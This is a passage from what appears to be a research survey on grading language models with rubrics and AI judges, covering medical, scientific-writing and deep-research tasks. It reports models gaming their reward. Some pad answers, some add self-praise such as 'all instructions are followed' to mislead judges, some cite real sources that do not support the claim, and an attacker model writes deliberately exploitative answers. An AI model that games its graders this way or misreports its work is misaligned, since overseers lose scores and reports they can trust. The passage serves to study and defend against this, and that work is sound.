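| Reward used in training | Physicians' consensus criteria | Question-specific criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
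| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, with no credit unless the whole group is met | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, judged together for one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

A failure clause names something that cancels the credit for a whole group, such as delaying urgent care.

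Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss, so the weighted sum was part of the problem. But even the best reward left the model far below its original score. Failure clauses, a kind of penalty, added only 2.3 points, about as much as the results varied between runs. Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but hardly helped, so length alone did not cause the decline.

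The two explanations are compatible. Before any training, the researchers edited the original model's answers and recorded how the weighted sum changed. Naming one more relevant item, without explaining it, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, which illustrates the weakness of a weighted sum. Adding a needless, high-risk medical test barely changed it (+0.3), because no criterion prohibited such tests and so there was no penalty for them.

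However, the same study found that this kind of training, with a weighted sum, improved writing by 16.0 points on the corresponding measure, and the study does not fully explain why.

### Scoring every sentence

*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of adding penalties, using the same base model and medical questions as Mahmoud and colleagues. GPT-5.4 then compared the trained models with the original, without using a rubric.

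| Reward | Preferred to the original | Average length (characters) | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 2,432 | 22.6 |
| Weighted sum | 3.1% | 9,195 | 35.7 |
| Added criteria for accuracy and necessity | 4.3% | 8,457 | 37.6 |
| More weight on absence-based criteria | 8.5% | 9,106 | 36.4 |
| New criteria added during training | 10.6% | 8,736 | 38.7 |
| Judge's overall preference | 65.4% | 3,584 | 27.5 |
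| Rubric score combined with precision | 68.0% | 3,533 | 32.5 |

Adding penalties alone barely worked. The two general criteria required every claim to be correct and every part of the answer to be necessary, but each was all-or-nothing, and they were added to a list that already averaged about 26 criteria. Giving more weight to the existing absence-based criteria couldn't make them cover errors that nobody had anticipated.

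The successful method, FORK, checks the whole answer. A language model splits the answer into sentences and decides whether each one is factually correct and contributes enough to meeting the rubric. Precision is the share of sentences that pass both tests. When several sentences serve the same criterion, they divide its credit between them, so repetition doesn't help. The reward then combines precision with the rubric score:

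reward = 2 × precision × rubric score / (precision + rubric score)

Suppose an answer has 20 sentences, 8 of them correct and necessary, and a rubric score of 0.80. Its precision is 0.40 and its reward is 0.53. If the model doubles the length to 40 sentences but adds only one useful sentence, raising the rubric score to 0.85, precision falls to 0.225 and the reward to 0.36. A weighted sum would have given the longer answer a higher reward than the shorter one.

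This is better evidence about the cause than the earlier correlations, because Ryu and colleagues changed the reward and the result reversed. However, their judge used the original study's instructions, which emphasized short, accurate answers, and FORK rewards much the same qualities. With different instructions, GPT-5.4 still preferred the FORK-trained model to the original model in 84.8% of cases.

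FORK also counts a sentence as necessary only if it helps to meet a criterion, so an answer can lose reward for including useful advice that the rubric's writer forgot. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) found a related tradeoff in long factual answers. Strict rewards for supported claims made the answers safer but less informative, while rubric rewards alone restored the content but left claims less well supported. Combining the two with a reward for relevance worked best.

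A simpler penalty charges for length. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes one that the makers of the HealthBench Professional benchmark introduced for scoring, not training:

adjusted score = score − c × (length in characters − 2,000)

For the hardest HealthBench questions, the report sets the length penalty coefficient c at 0.0000784, so a 4,000-character answer loses about 16 points out of 100. The penalty discourages padding, but it deducts as much for a vital warning as for filler of the same length.

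### Changing the rubric while the model trains

Other remedies keep the reward a weighted sum but change the criteria. Rezaei and colleagues use a language model to regularly compare answers from the current model with answers from an earlier version. It looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new criteria, about eight per question. Some of these target padding. For example, one requires the answer to avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration".

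They trained Qwen2.5-7B on their own questions with human-written rubrics. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares chatbot answers, the win rate was 46.4% with the fixed rubrics and 55.0% with the updated ones. The gap narrowed to 28.0% versus 30.4% on a version of the benchmark that corrects for length. The untrained model scored 28.2% on that version, so by this measure the fixed rubrics hadn't helped. In the table from Ryu and colleagues, updating the rubrics was the best of the methods that kept a weighted sum, but the original model still won nearly nine times out of ten.

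Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, instead leave out a random share of each rubric's criteria at each training step, so a trick that satisfies one criterion earns nothing on the steps that omit it. All 16 answers to a question are scored on the same remaining criteria, which keeps the comparison between them fair.

They trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the answers on separate benchmarks. These are the largest model's average scores late in training:

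| Share of criteria ignored | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria ignored. The peaks were similar, so a developer who stopped training at the right time would have gained little from dropout. In medicine, ignoring 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than ignoring none. A method that gave more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers scored 27.0, which was also slightly worse than ignoring none. Each setting had a single run.

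Overlapping criteria weaken dropout, because a duplicate can keep rewarding a trick after the original criterion is dropped. If a rubric has three criteria about citations and the program drops each independently half the time, it drops all three only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which would drop all three half the time. This improved the results further.

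Dropout only removes criteria, so it can't add a missing penalty. It does make the judge's errors harder to exploit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was still scoring the answers against written criteria, so the experiment doesn't show whether judges without a rubric would have rated them higher.

Fan and Yoon address both problems. Their judge gives three scores for each criterion: whether the answer meets it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts, so an answer that discusses regional guidelines can't get credit for a required question that it leaves out. The reward also drops if the answer as a whole makes unsupported claims or is padded. Between stages of training, the method gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the model often fails. It also clarifies vague wording. For example, "considers the patient's location" might become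 "asks for the patient's location".

They tested the method on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with known answers, which avoids relying on a judge's taste:

| Model | Ordinary rubric training | Best of three other training algorithms | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 72.4% | 76.6% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 76.6% | 76.8% |
| Gemma-e2b | 51.6% | 70.8% | 72.0% |

Changing the training algorithm produced most of the large improvement over ordinary training. The remaining differences of 0.2 to 1.8 points could be chance, because each setting was run only once.

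Developers can also repair a rubric before training starts, which *RubricArmor* (2026) describes as complementary to remedies like these. But a rubric improved during one training run isn't necessarily a better starting point for another. When Fan and Yoon retrained Qwen3-4B from the beginning with MetaRubric's final rubric, the model scored 9.04 on the accuracy part of the hardest HealthBench questions, compared with 10.56 after ordinary training with the original rubric and 13.02 with the full method. They suggest that the rubric updates help because they match the errors the model is making at the time.

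## Rubrics that favour fluent and confident writing

Training on medical rubrics made answers longer, which gave them more chances to earn points. But AI judges also prefer certain kinds of writing even when the length is the same. In September 2026, researchers at Meta reported that judges usually preferred an AI-written section of a scientific paper to the authors' published version. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gave the full details in October.

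### The missing section

The researchers took computer science papers and removed the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion. A model read the rest of the paper and wrote a replacement, which had to stay within about 15% of the original's length. Without that limit, models wrote replacements up to three times as long as the originals. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 each served as both writer and judge.

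In one test, the judge compared the two versions without a rubric. It saw each pair in both orders, and a version won only if the judge chose it both times. The model's version won 63.5% to 84.6% of the comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. (These percentages match 33 and 44 out of 52, the number of sections in a small set that Meta took from 13 papers.)

With a standard rubric, the model's version scored higher every time. A model wrote four to six weighted criteria for each missing section, following general instructions that GPT-5.6 had written. The instructions were to name the concrete claims, methods, results or earlier work that a strong section had to convey, and to avoid criteria that could apply to any paper. The judge scored each criterion from 0 to 10, and a program multiplied the weighted average by a length factor. This factor was 1 for a section between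 88% and 115% of the original's length, and fell to zero over a further 20%.

Warning against generic criteria, though usually good advice, here produced checklists of the paper's contents. For a paper presenting a faster search program, a rubric for the conclusion might give points for naming the program's main parts, the test datasets and the exact speedup. A model can fit all of these into 200 words. The authors have already reported them earlier in the paper, so they may use the conclusion to explain why the speedup matters and lose points for omitting the details. Li and colleagues found that such rubrics rewarded a "mini-paper" within each section.

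### Learning a rubric from published writing

Li and colleagues assumed that the published section ought to win, and had a model revise the instructions until it did. Each round had three steps:

1. A model followed the current instructions to write a rubric for each missing section.
2. A judge used the rubric to score the human and AI versions.
3. Another model, Kimi K2.6, saw the average scores and the judge's short reasons, with the human versions' worst defeats at the top, and rewrote the instructions.

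Kimi K2.6 had no access to the sections, which made it harder to reward quirks of their wording. It also had a word limit, so it had to merge rules instead of just adding new ones. The researchers used eight papers for these revisions and five others to check the results. On those five, the average human score rose from 3.4 to 5.0, while the average for Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model, fell from 7.6 to 2.7. About three quarters of the change in the gap between them came from the model's lower scores.

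The best instructions suggested these criteria:

| Criterion | Share of weight | What loses points |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the section's purpose | 35–40% | Details that belong in another section |
| Selects and connects the right points | 25–30% | Lists of terms, minor points made to look important |
| Is concise | 15–20% | Padding, repetition, obvious statements |
| Is precise where the section needs it | 10–15% | Vague paraphrase, excessive technical detail |

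A single minor detail from another section caps the score on the first criterion at 5 out of 10. This would correct the bias toward mini-papers, but some of the rules are rigid. For example, one rule bars abstracts from describing methods, although many good computer science abstracts describe them.

The method also depends on the published sections being better than the model's, but the study reports no human comparison of the two. Muse Spark 1.1 had chosen the 13 papers as the best written of 400. If some of the model's sections were better, the original judges were right about those, and the new rubrics were built to reverse correct verdicts.

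Under the new rubrics, human sections beat GPT-5.6's by 1.39 points when they came from well-written papers, 0.95 from average ones and 0.37 from poorly written ones. The rubrics therefore seem to respond to quality. But even sections from the poorly written papers scored higher than GPT-5.6's, so the rubrics may also reward habits that are merely typical of human authors.

### Training against the new rubrics

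The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, using the new rubric scores as the reward. After the first round of training, they built new rubrics to separate the human sections from the trained model's, and trained on both sets. They built a third set against the resulting model but used it only for testing. In this table, GPT-5.6 is the judge and the human original always scores 10:

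| Writer | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, untrained | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After one round of training | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| After two rounds | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 |

The first round looks like reward hacking. The model overtook the human authors on the rubrics it trained on, but its score fell by 3.4 points on the second set and did not improve on the third. The second round reversed the drop on the second set and raised the score on the third by 1.2 points. That gain on the third set is the best evidence in the table that the training improved the writing.

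Li and colleagues rank each model by its lowest score across the rubric sets, which puts their Qwen model first with 9.6, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 9.4. But Claude's lowest score comes from the first set, which the Qwen model was trained on. The two models tie on the third set, which is a hard test for the Qwen model because it was designed to expose that model's remaining weaknesses.

The researchers also trained models to continue novels and write Wikipedia sections, for only one round each. The score for continuing novels rose from 2.8 to 8.2, higher than every other AI model tested, but it came from the same kind of rubric the model had trained on. Given how one round affected the paper-writing model, that score needs to be checked against other rubrics.

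Counting the words per sentence revealed a problem that the story rubric had missed. The trained model's sentences averaged 27 words, compared with 17 for the human authors and 13 for the untrained model. The researchers then multiplied the rubric score by a measure of how closely 12 countable features, such as sentence length and punctuation, matched the human passage. This reduced the average sentence length to 20 words, and the rubric score stayed at 8.2.

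The Wikipedia score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. Li and colleagues partly blame the judge used in training. A good rubric can fail with a weak judge. When two judges used the same set of learned story rubrics, GPT-5.6 scored the human passages 4.52 points higher than Muse Spark 1.1's, while the untrained Qwen3.5-27B scored them 0.80 points lower.

### The 38 human judgments

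When Meta announced the work, Jason Weston, one of the researchers, wrote on X that they had "solved the AI slop problem". Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) points out that the human evidence consisted of 38 judgments. In 18 of them, the researchers compared sections that the trained and untrained models had written for their own papers, without knowing which model had written which, and preferred the trained model's version 16 times. In the other 20, they compared story continuations and preferred the trained model's version 19 times.

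Luck is an unlikely explanation. If the researchers had chosen by coin toss, the trained model would have won at least 16 of 18 comparisons about once in 1,500 tries. The bigger limitation is that the comparison was easy, because the trained model only had to beat its own untrained version, which scored 2.8 out of 10 on stories. Nobody compared the trained model with the human originals or with a leading AI model.

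The judges also weren't independent. Their 18 judgments are expert in the sense that authors know their own papers best. But they had also spent months thinking about why mini-papers are bad, and they said they preferred the trained model because the untrained one was poorly focused and included too much detail. Readers who had never seen the rubric might care about other things.

The results support the narrower claim that this training brought a mid-sized model's writing closer to its developers' taste. The October paper is more cautious than the announcement. It calls the human tests small and preliminary and says the rubrics may still be biased toward the trained model.

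### Changing the meaning or only the style

Meta's test can't show whether the judges were wrong, because nobody knows for certain which section was better. A cleaner test changes one thing in a text, so the right response is known in advance. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with scientific claims, asking judges whether a claim went further than its evidence.

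Suppose a trial supports the statement "The drug may relieve pain in adults." The edits worked roughly like this:

| Edit | New statement | Should the verdict change? |
|---|---|---|
| Style only | In adults, the drug may relieve pain. | No |
| Wider scope | The drug may relieve pain in adults and children. | Yes |
| Greater certainty | The drug relieves pain in adults. | Yes |

Human annotators decided which edits changed the meaning, so the test didn't rely on one model's opinion of another. The researchers then calculated two numbers:

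- invariance = share of style edits after which the verdict stays the same
- sensitivity = share of meaning edits after which the verdict changes

Neither invariance nor sensitivity is enough alone, because a judge that approves everything has perfect invariance and zero sensitivity, while one that reverses its verdict after any edit has the opposite. The researchers asked each judge for a graded score and set the pass mark themselves, which let them compare judges at similar levels of invariance.

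Seven judges had an invariance of 0.945 but a sensitivity of only 0.319, so they missed about two thirds of the changes in meaning. All seven were worse at noticing increases in a claim's certainty than increases in its scope, by 0.121 on average. A writer who deletes "may" from an unproven claim will therefore usually get the same verdict.

The high invariance also suggests that polish alone may not explain Meta's result. Its judges may have favored the model's sections mainly for covering more of the paper. However, testing small edits to single claims can't rule out an effect from the fluency of a whole section.

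Researchers usually validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with a public set of labelled answers, but this may not reveal a bias towards fluent and confident writing. Chen and colleagues tested simple programs that compared two answers by their surface form, not their meaning. On five public datasets, the programs reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels, compared with about 50% for guessing. The highest figure was for human votes in MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons.

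The voters didn't necessarily care only about form, since better answers are often better organized too. But a judge could agree with two thirds of those votes without understanding the answers. RewardBench, another of the datasets, tried to remove length as a clue by ensuring that the better answer was never the longer one. This reversed the clue, and choosing the shorter answer is now correct 59.7% of the time.

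### Answers that praise themselves

A model can also win points by claiming that its answer is good. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes training Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions, with a rubric for each prompt. Early in the project, the model began adding lines such as "all instructions are followed", which sometimes misled the judge.

The researchers trained a better judge and added two criteria to every rubric. One required the answer to be free of "weird artifacts" such as lengthy self-evaluation, and the other required it to be complete, with no sentence cut off at the end. An answer received a reward only if it met every criterion. If the reward had been a weighted sum over a long rubric, failing one of these two criteria might have lowered it too little to matter.

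In one example, the prompt asked for five number jokes for a kindergarten class. The model trained without the two criteria followed nearly every joke with a note on which requirements it met, then revised one joke and repeated the whole set. When trained with them, it gave only the five jokes. He et al. say the criteria fully solved the problem, but they support this with examples and don't report how often the model praised itself before and after the change.

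Removing self-praise also doesn't make the rest of an answer correct. In another example, a user wanted a party invitation with only five exclamation points. The model trained with the original judge kept rewriting the invitation and discussing its count. The model trained with the better judge wrote a clean invitation, but it had ten exclamation points.

### When the rule also penalizes doubt

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, had already adopted similar rules for Kimi K2, a model it released in 2025. For open-ended questions, a version of the model compared pairs of its own answers using several rubrics. To counter reward hacking, two rules barred answers from opening with a compliment to the user, such as "Good question!", and from explaining why they were good.

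Moonshot acknowledged that its rubrics might favor answers that sound confident even when the question is uncertain or subjective. It said the rules discouraged disclaimers such as "I might be wrong", and another part of the rubric preferred a single, clear answer when a user asked for a choice. The two published rules don't mention disclaimers, but a judge told to penalize a model's comments on its own answer can easily penalize "I might be wrong" as well as "this is a perfect response". Moonshot did not measure how often this happened.

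A simple calculation shows the incentive. Suppose a correct answer earns 5 points, a wrong one earns nothing, and expressing doubt costs 1 point. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected scores are:

- confident answer: 5p
- answer with doubt: 5p − 1

Expressing doubt never raises the expected score, even if the model is guessing. If a confident wrong answer loses 5 points, the expected score for confidence becomes 5p − 5(1 − p), or 10p − 5, where p is the probability that the answer is correct. Expressing doubt then gives a higher expected score whenever p is below 0.8. The penalty works only if the judge can tell that the answer is wrong.

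Rewarding every disclaimer would encourage excessive hedging, like the surge in safety disclaimers during Scale AI's medical training. A better criterion would reward an answer for identifying what is uncertain and why. For example, an answer might say that the usual dose is 5 mg but that a patient with kidney disease may need less.

A narrower rule against self-praise would also help. Moonshot used a separate check for answers that falsely claimed to have followed a task's explicit instructions. Such a check can catch a false "all instructions are followed" without affecting an honest "I'm not sure."

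Moonshot said that future versions might handle uncertainty more carefully. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a later model trained with more finely graded judgments and several alternative rubrics for different kinds of task, partly to prevent reward hacking. A trick that works on one rubric may fail on another, but using several rubrics won't protect honest doubt if they all reward confidence. The judging criteria listed in the report include helpfulness, relevance and an appropriate level of detail, but not expressing uncertainty where it is warranted.

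*Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) has a model write rubrics from several points of view, including that of an ordinary user. The instructions for that role describe someone who dislikes excessive hedging but considers confident nonsense worse than an honest "I'm not sure." A judge applying a rubric based on this preference still has to recognize which confident answers are nonsense.

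## Research reports and facts the judge cannot look up

False statements are especially hard to recognize in the long reports of deep research agents, which are language models that search the web and write up what they find with citations. Rubrics for these reports often require that the facts be accurate and that the sources exist and support the text, but the judge may receive only the report.

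A criterion is ungrounded when the judge cannot apply it using the prompt, the answer and any other material supplied. In their audit of reusable rubrics, Roy and colleagues checked for the opposite property, which they call response observability. Because the material supplied varies between setups, the same wording can be sound in one and ungrounded in another, which is partly why the simulated panel barely detected the flaw.

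### Two systems and what their judges see

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchRubrics*, present 101 research questions with 2,593 criteria, all written by people and weighted from −5 to +5. The first two columns here paraphrase examples from the paper:

| Task | What a good report does | What the judge needs to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Compare X and Y and recommend one | Compares them on relevant traits and makes a clear recommendation | The report |
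| Explain a medical treatment | Also mentions side effects or costs | The report, plus medical facts to know whether they are right |
| Summarize recent findings on language models | Cites key papers and links claims to sources | The report, plus the papers to know whether they support the claims |

The judge gets the report and one criterion, with instructions to rely only on what is explicitly in the document. It can see that a report cites a paper for a claim, but not what the paper found.

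Nine experts scored 303 reports from three commercial systems, and three AI judges scored the same reports. When the only verdicts were met and unmet, the judges' F1 scores against the experts, averaged over the two verdicts, were between 0.72 and 0.76. Allowing "partially satisfied" lowered the scores to between 0.53 and 0.57. Criteria about references and about combining information accounted for a slightly larger share of the disagreements than of the criteria. An expert and a judge can also agree on a reference criterion and both be wrong, because an expert who doesn't open the link can be misled by the same neat citation.

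In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train a small research agent. Their judge, GPT-4.1-mini, received the question, the report and one criterion, but no sources, so the researchers tried to put the facts into the criteria. Before training, a program searched the web for each question and passed the results to the model that wrote the rubric. The paper distinguishes descriptive criteria, such as "The response should discuss benchmarks", from assertive ones, which name the benchmarks. A report can meet the descriptive criterion by inventing a benchmark.

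| How the model wrote the rubric | Assertive criteria | Accuracy of their facts | Average benchmark score after 500 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general rubric for all questions | 0% | – | 54.8 |
| From memory | 22% | 0.94 | 55.6 |
| From search results | 56% | 0.97 | 56.7 |
| Updated during training from the agent's own searches | 52% | 1.00 | – |

The agent scored 54.7 before this training, and rubrics written from search results improved its score by only about a point more than rubrics written from memory. The difference was largest on HealthBench, where rubrics from memory lowered the score from 37.5 to 34.8 and rubrics from search results raised it to 37.9. The accuracy figures are generous, because the model that checked the facts didn't mark down claims when it found no evidence for or against them.

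A separate citation reward did use the sources. A model split the report into claims, and the judge compared each claim with the passages it cited. The judge rated support r as 1, 0.5 or 0, and relevance p as 1 or 0:

claim score = 2rp / (r + p)

citation reward = 0.6 × average claim score + 0.4 × share of citations that point to a retrieved passage

A relevant passage that only partly supports its claim scores 0.67, and one that doesn't support it scores 0. But a report in which no citation supports its claim still gets 0.4, because the passages exist. The same claims would get 0 if they needed citations and had none, so a model gains by adding real references that don't support its claims. When the researchers ran part of the training with and without the citation reward, the results were similar.

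### Judging from memory and plausibility

Without the evidence, a judge can rely only on what it learned in training and how plausible the text sounds. That knowledge is least reliable for recent or obscure facts, which are often the reason someone asked for research. Judging by plausibility favors fluent writing, which judges already tend to overrate.

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested the same judges with and without the source material. In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain the answer. A judge that was given only this reply found nothing wrong in three runs, since declining to guess looks responsible. When it was also given the passages, it reported that the first gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

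The researchers also used LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that tests whether source documents support statements. They averaged how often a judge flagged unsupported statements and how often it left supported ones alone, so guessing would score 0.5. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but the best score without the source was still far below the worst score with it. A judge that correctly remembers a fact missing from the document is marked wrong, so the scores without the source somewhat understate how well judges remember facts, but a citation criterion also tests whether a source supports a statement.

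### How often citations fail, and whether scores notice

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, fetched the pages cited in reports by 14 models. They checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the claim. Four of the models give an idea of the range:

| Model | Link works | Relevant page | Page supports claim |
|---|---|---|---|
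| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Raising the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150 lowered support from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while the links and topics stayed good.

These figures don't mean that half the claims were false, because a claim also failed if the page didn't mention it or the judge was uncertain. The program applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, probably including some that the writer didn't mean to attribute to that source. Newer models may do better. But other work has found similar problems. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) cites an audit that found citation accuracy of 40% to 80%, and *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial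 LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark on which the best system reached 65% for citation quality.

Rubric scores can miss these failures. Sharma and colleagues report that Google's research agent produced 111 citations with 81% accuracy, while Perplexity's produced 31 with 90% accuracy. That is about 21 bad citations against 3, yet Google's agent had the higher rubric score, 67.7% against 56.6%. Its reports were about four times as long and probably met more criteria for that reason, so it may have deserved its lead on coverage, but the score didn't reveal the additional bad citations.

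*DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, tested this more directly. The researchers chose 20 questions with fast-changing answers, such as whether TikTok is legal in the United States. For each, they produced a current report (as of December 2025) and two that simulated older knowledge. They scored the reports with DeepResearch Bench, whose rubrics come from a language model that can't search. The average comprehensiveness score was 50.02 for the current reports and 50.04 for those that stopped at January 2025. The researchers were promoting a rival method, but their result still shows a flaw in the rubrics, which gave current reports no advantage in comprehensiveness over reports 11 months out of date.

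### Writing the answer into the criterion

The simplest remedy is to make the criterion self-contained. For example, "mentions the capital of Canada" becomes "mentions that the capital of Canada is Ottawa", so the judge only has to compare two pieces of text.

Finding the facts takes work. ResearchRubrics took more than 2,800 hours of human labor, or a little over an hour per criterion, including writing and reviewing the questions. Having a model fill in the details takes less work but is risky. When Sharma and colleagues had a model expand the criteria with facts, definitions and examples, the best judge's F1 score against the experts fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56. They attribute the drop to shifts in meaning and emphasis. The model may also have added false facts, since it was instructed to supply missing information. Short examples written by people raised the score by one to three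 points.

A self-contained criterion checks only the fact it contains. In an example from *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but puts it in Asia gets full marks under a rubric that checks only the capital. A long report contains hundreds of claims that no criterion covers.

The stored answer can also go out of date. A criterion about TikTok's legal status could be right when written and wrong a few months later, and the judge would then penalize up-to-date reports. A vague criterion would at least give the judge a chance of grading those reports correctly.

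A rubric can also omit correct answers that its writer didn't foresee. ResearchRubrics tells its judge that the examples in a criterion are correct but not exhaustive, and that it should decide what else counts. This protects good answers that aren't listed, but the judge must again rely on its memory. Kumar and colleagues found a similar problem with reference answers. When the judge of a news summary saw a correct reference summary beside the article, it lost 82% of the precision that the article had added, presumably because it treated harmless differences from the reference as errors. A reference did help on questions with a single answer, so this remedy is much better suited to questions like the capital of Canada than to open ones like the causes of a war.

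### Impossible questions and wrong answer keys

In the worst case, the stored answer was never right. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 169 tasks that call for a conclusion the supplied documents can't support. Some questions have a false premise, some require a complete list that nobody could compile, and others rely on sources that contradict each other. An honest answer has to point out the problem.

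One task requires a single percentage for the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and only very weak evidence about hospital patients. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave 20 of 100 points for answering "0.0%" on prevention, reasoning that no trials meant zero probability, and another 30 for giving one number without hedging. An answer of 0.0% scored 100, while an honest answer explaining that no figure could be derived scored 36. The 0.0% criterion was self-contained and easy to apply, and Sonnet had all the documents when writing it.

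The test has four steps:

1. A model writes a rubric from the question and the documents.
2. An attacker, Claude Opus 5, reads the rubric and writes an answer to score as highly as possible.
3. A judge scores this answer and an honest one.
4. A verifier compares the attacker's answer with a hidden certificate that lists what the evidence does and doesn't allow.

A rubric counts as exploited if the attacker's answer breaks the certificate and scores at least as well as the honest answer. On 150 tasks, 8% of the rubrics by Claude Opus 5 and 26% of those by GPT-5.4-mini were exploited, and the rates for nine other models fell in between. On 45 hard tasks, the rates ranged from 36% to 98%, but the researchers had picked these tasks because at least two of three reference models had failed on them.

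Rubrics based on the certificates were never exploited on the hard tasks (0 of 45). That is nearly guaranteed, because the verifier used the same certificates. The result still shows that a rubric can score these tasks fairly when its writer knows the right answer or knows that there isn't one. Adding an instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence only partly reduced the exploitation rate, from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6-sol and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. The drops for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol could be due to chance. Qin and colleagues didn't test whether the instruction made the rubrics reward refusals on questions that do have an answer.

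The percentages depend heavily on the verifier. With the rubrics, answers and scores held fixed, Claude Opus 5 found 15 exploits in 45 cases, Gemini-3.8-flash found 30 and GPT-5.6-sol found 34. Even the certificates needed correction. An early one accepted a flat "no" to whether vitamin D reduces mortality, repeating the ivermectin rubric's mistake of treating weak evidence as proof of no effect.

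*RubricBench* (2026) gives a similar example from another kind of task, where the instruction to "handle all cases" was impossible to follow. People wrote rubrics that rewarded honesty about what was feasible. A model wrote a rubric that mostly assessed which tools the answer used, and this reversed the verdict.

### Giving the judge the sources

Supplying the sources lets a judge check claims that nobody anticipated. This requires fetching the pages and paying for the judge to read them, though it rarely needs them in full. In experiments by Kumar and colleagues, giving the judge only the most relevant 11% of a source preserved 98% of its ability to find errors. Placing the right source among ten irrelevant documents reduced the share of errors found by 2 to 5 percentage points. Supplying a plausible but wrong document did more harm, raising false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free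 answer.

If a page fails to load, a judge could wrongly treat that as evidence against the claim. The instructions in *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, therefore separate "contradicted" from "insufficient material" and state that a failed download is not a contradiction. If a source supports only part of a claim, the judge must mark the support as partial.

Even a perfect check against the cited page shows only that the report represents the page correctly, and the page itself may be wrong or out of date. Ben Avraham and colleagues call it a fallacy to treat accurate citations as proof of accurate facts.

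Official-looking material can also make a judge miss problems it would otherwise catch. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether judges could tell if cited documents were still in force when given a publisher's record of replacements. With a complete record, they did almost as well as a simple lookup. When the researchers deleted some entries, the judges caught markedly fewer replaced documents than they had from the texts alone, usually without mentioning any conflict. Labeling the record as incomplete mostly fixed this for three of the four judges but also brought back their false alarms.

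### Letting the judge search

A judge with a search engine can check a report against sources the report doesn't cite. DREAM extracts a report's claims, including those without citations, writes neutrally worded queries for them and compares the claims with the search results. Its agent also searches before writing criteria. People rated the verifiability of its checklist questions on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.91 when the agent searched first and 0.75 when it didn't.

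Checking facts during training takes many searches. If a model writes 16 answers to each question, as in Scale AI's medical experiment, and each answer contains 30 checkable claims, the judge has 480 claims to look up for a single question. Search results also change, so the same report may get a different score next month.

A source can be real even if a search fails to find it. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), an automatic check agreed with human labels on only 46% of a sample, partly because it couldn't distinguish a nonexistent work from one missing from its databases. The researchers sent the 31,980 citations that the check had labeled fabricated or unverifiable to a language model with web search. If that model couldn't decide, the citation kept its original label, so a real but obscure work could still count as fabricated.

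### Dropping the criterion

If nobody can supply the evidence, the rubric's writer can delete the criterion. This takes no extra work, and the score no longer implies a check that never took place. Deleting the criterion loses very little information if the judge was already passing nearly every well-presented report. But false claims then carry no penalty, which is dangerous in training.

When a judge can verify only one of two related criteria, deleting just the other can be worse than keeping both. Suppose one criterion covers whether a report cites sources and another covers whether those sources support its claims. If the rubric's writer deletes the second because the judge can't see the sources, the judge will still give credit to any report with a list of references, even invented ones. The rubric's writer should delete both criteria or move them to a separate check by someone who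 can open the links.

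## Web agents whose success cannot be judged from their own account

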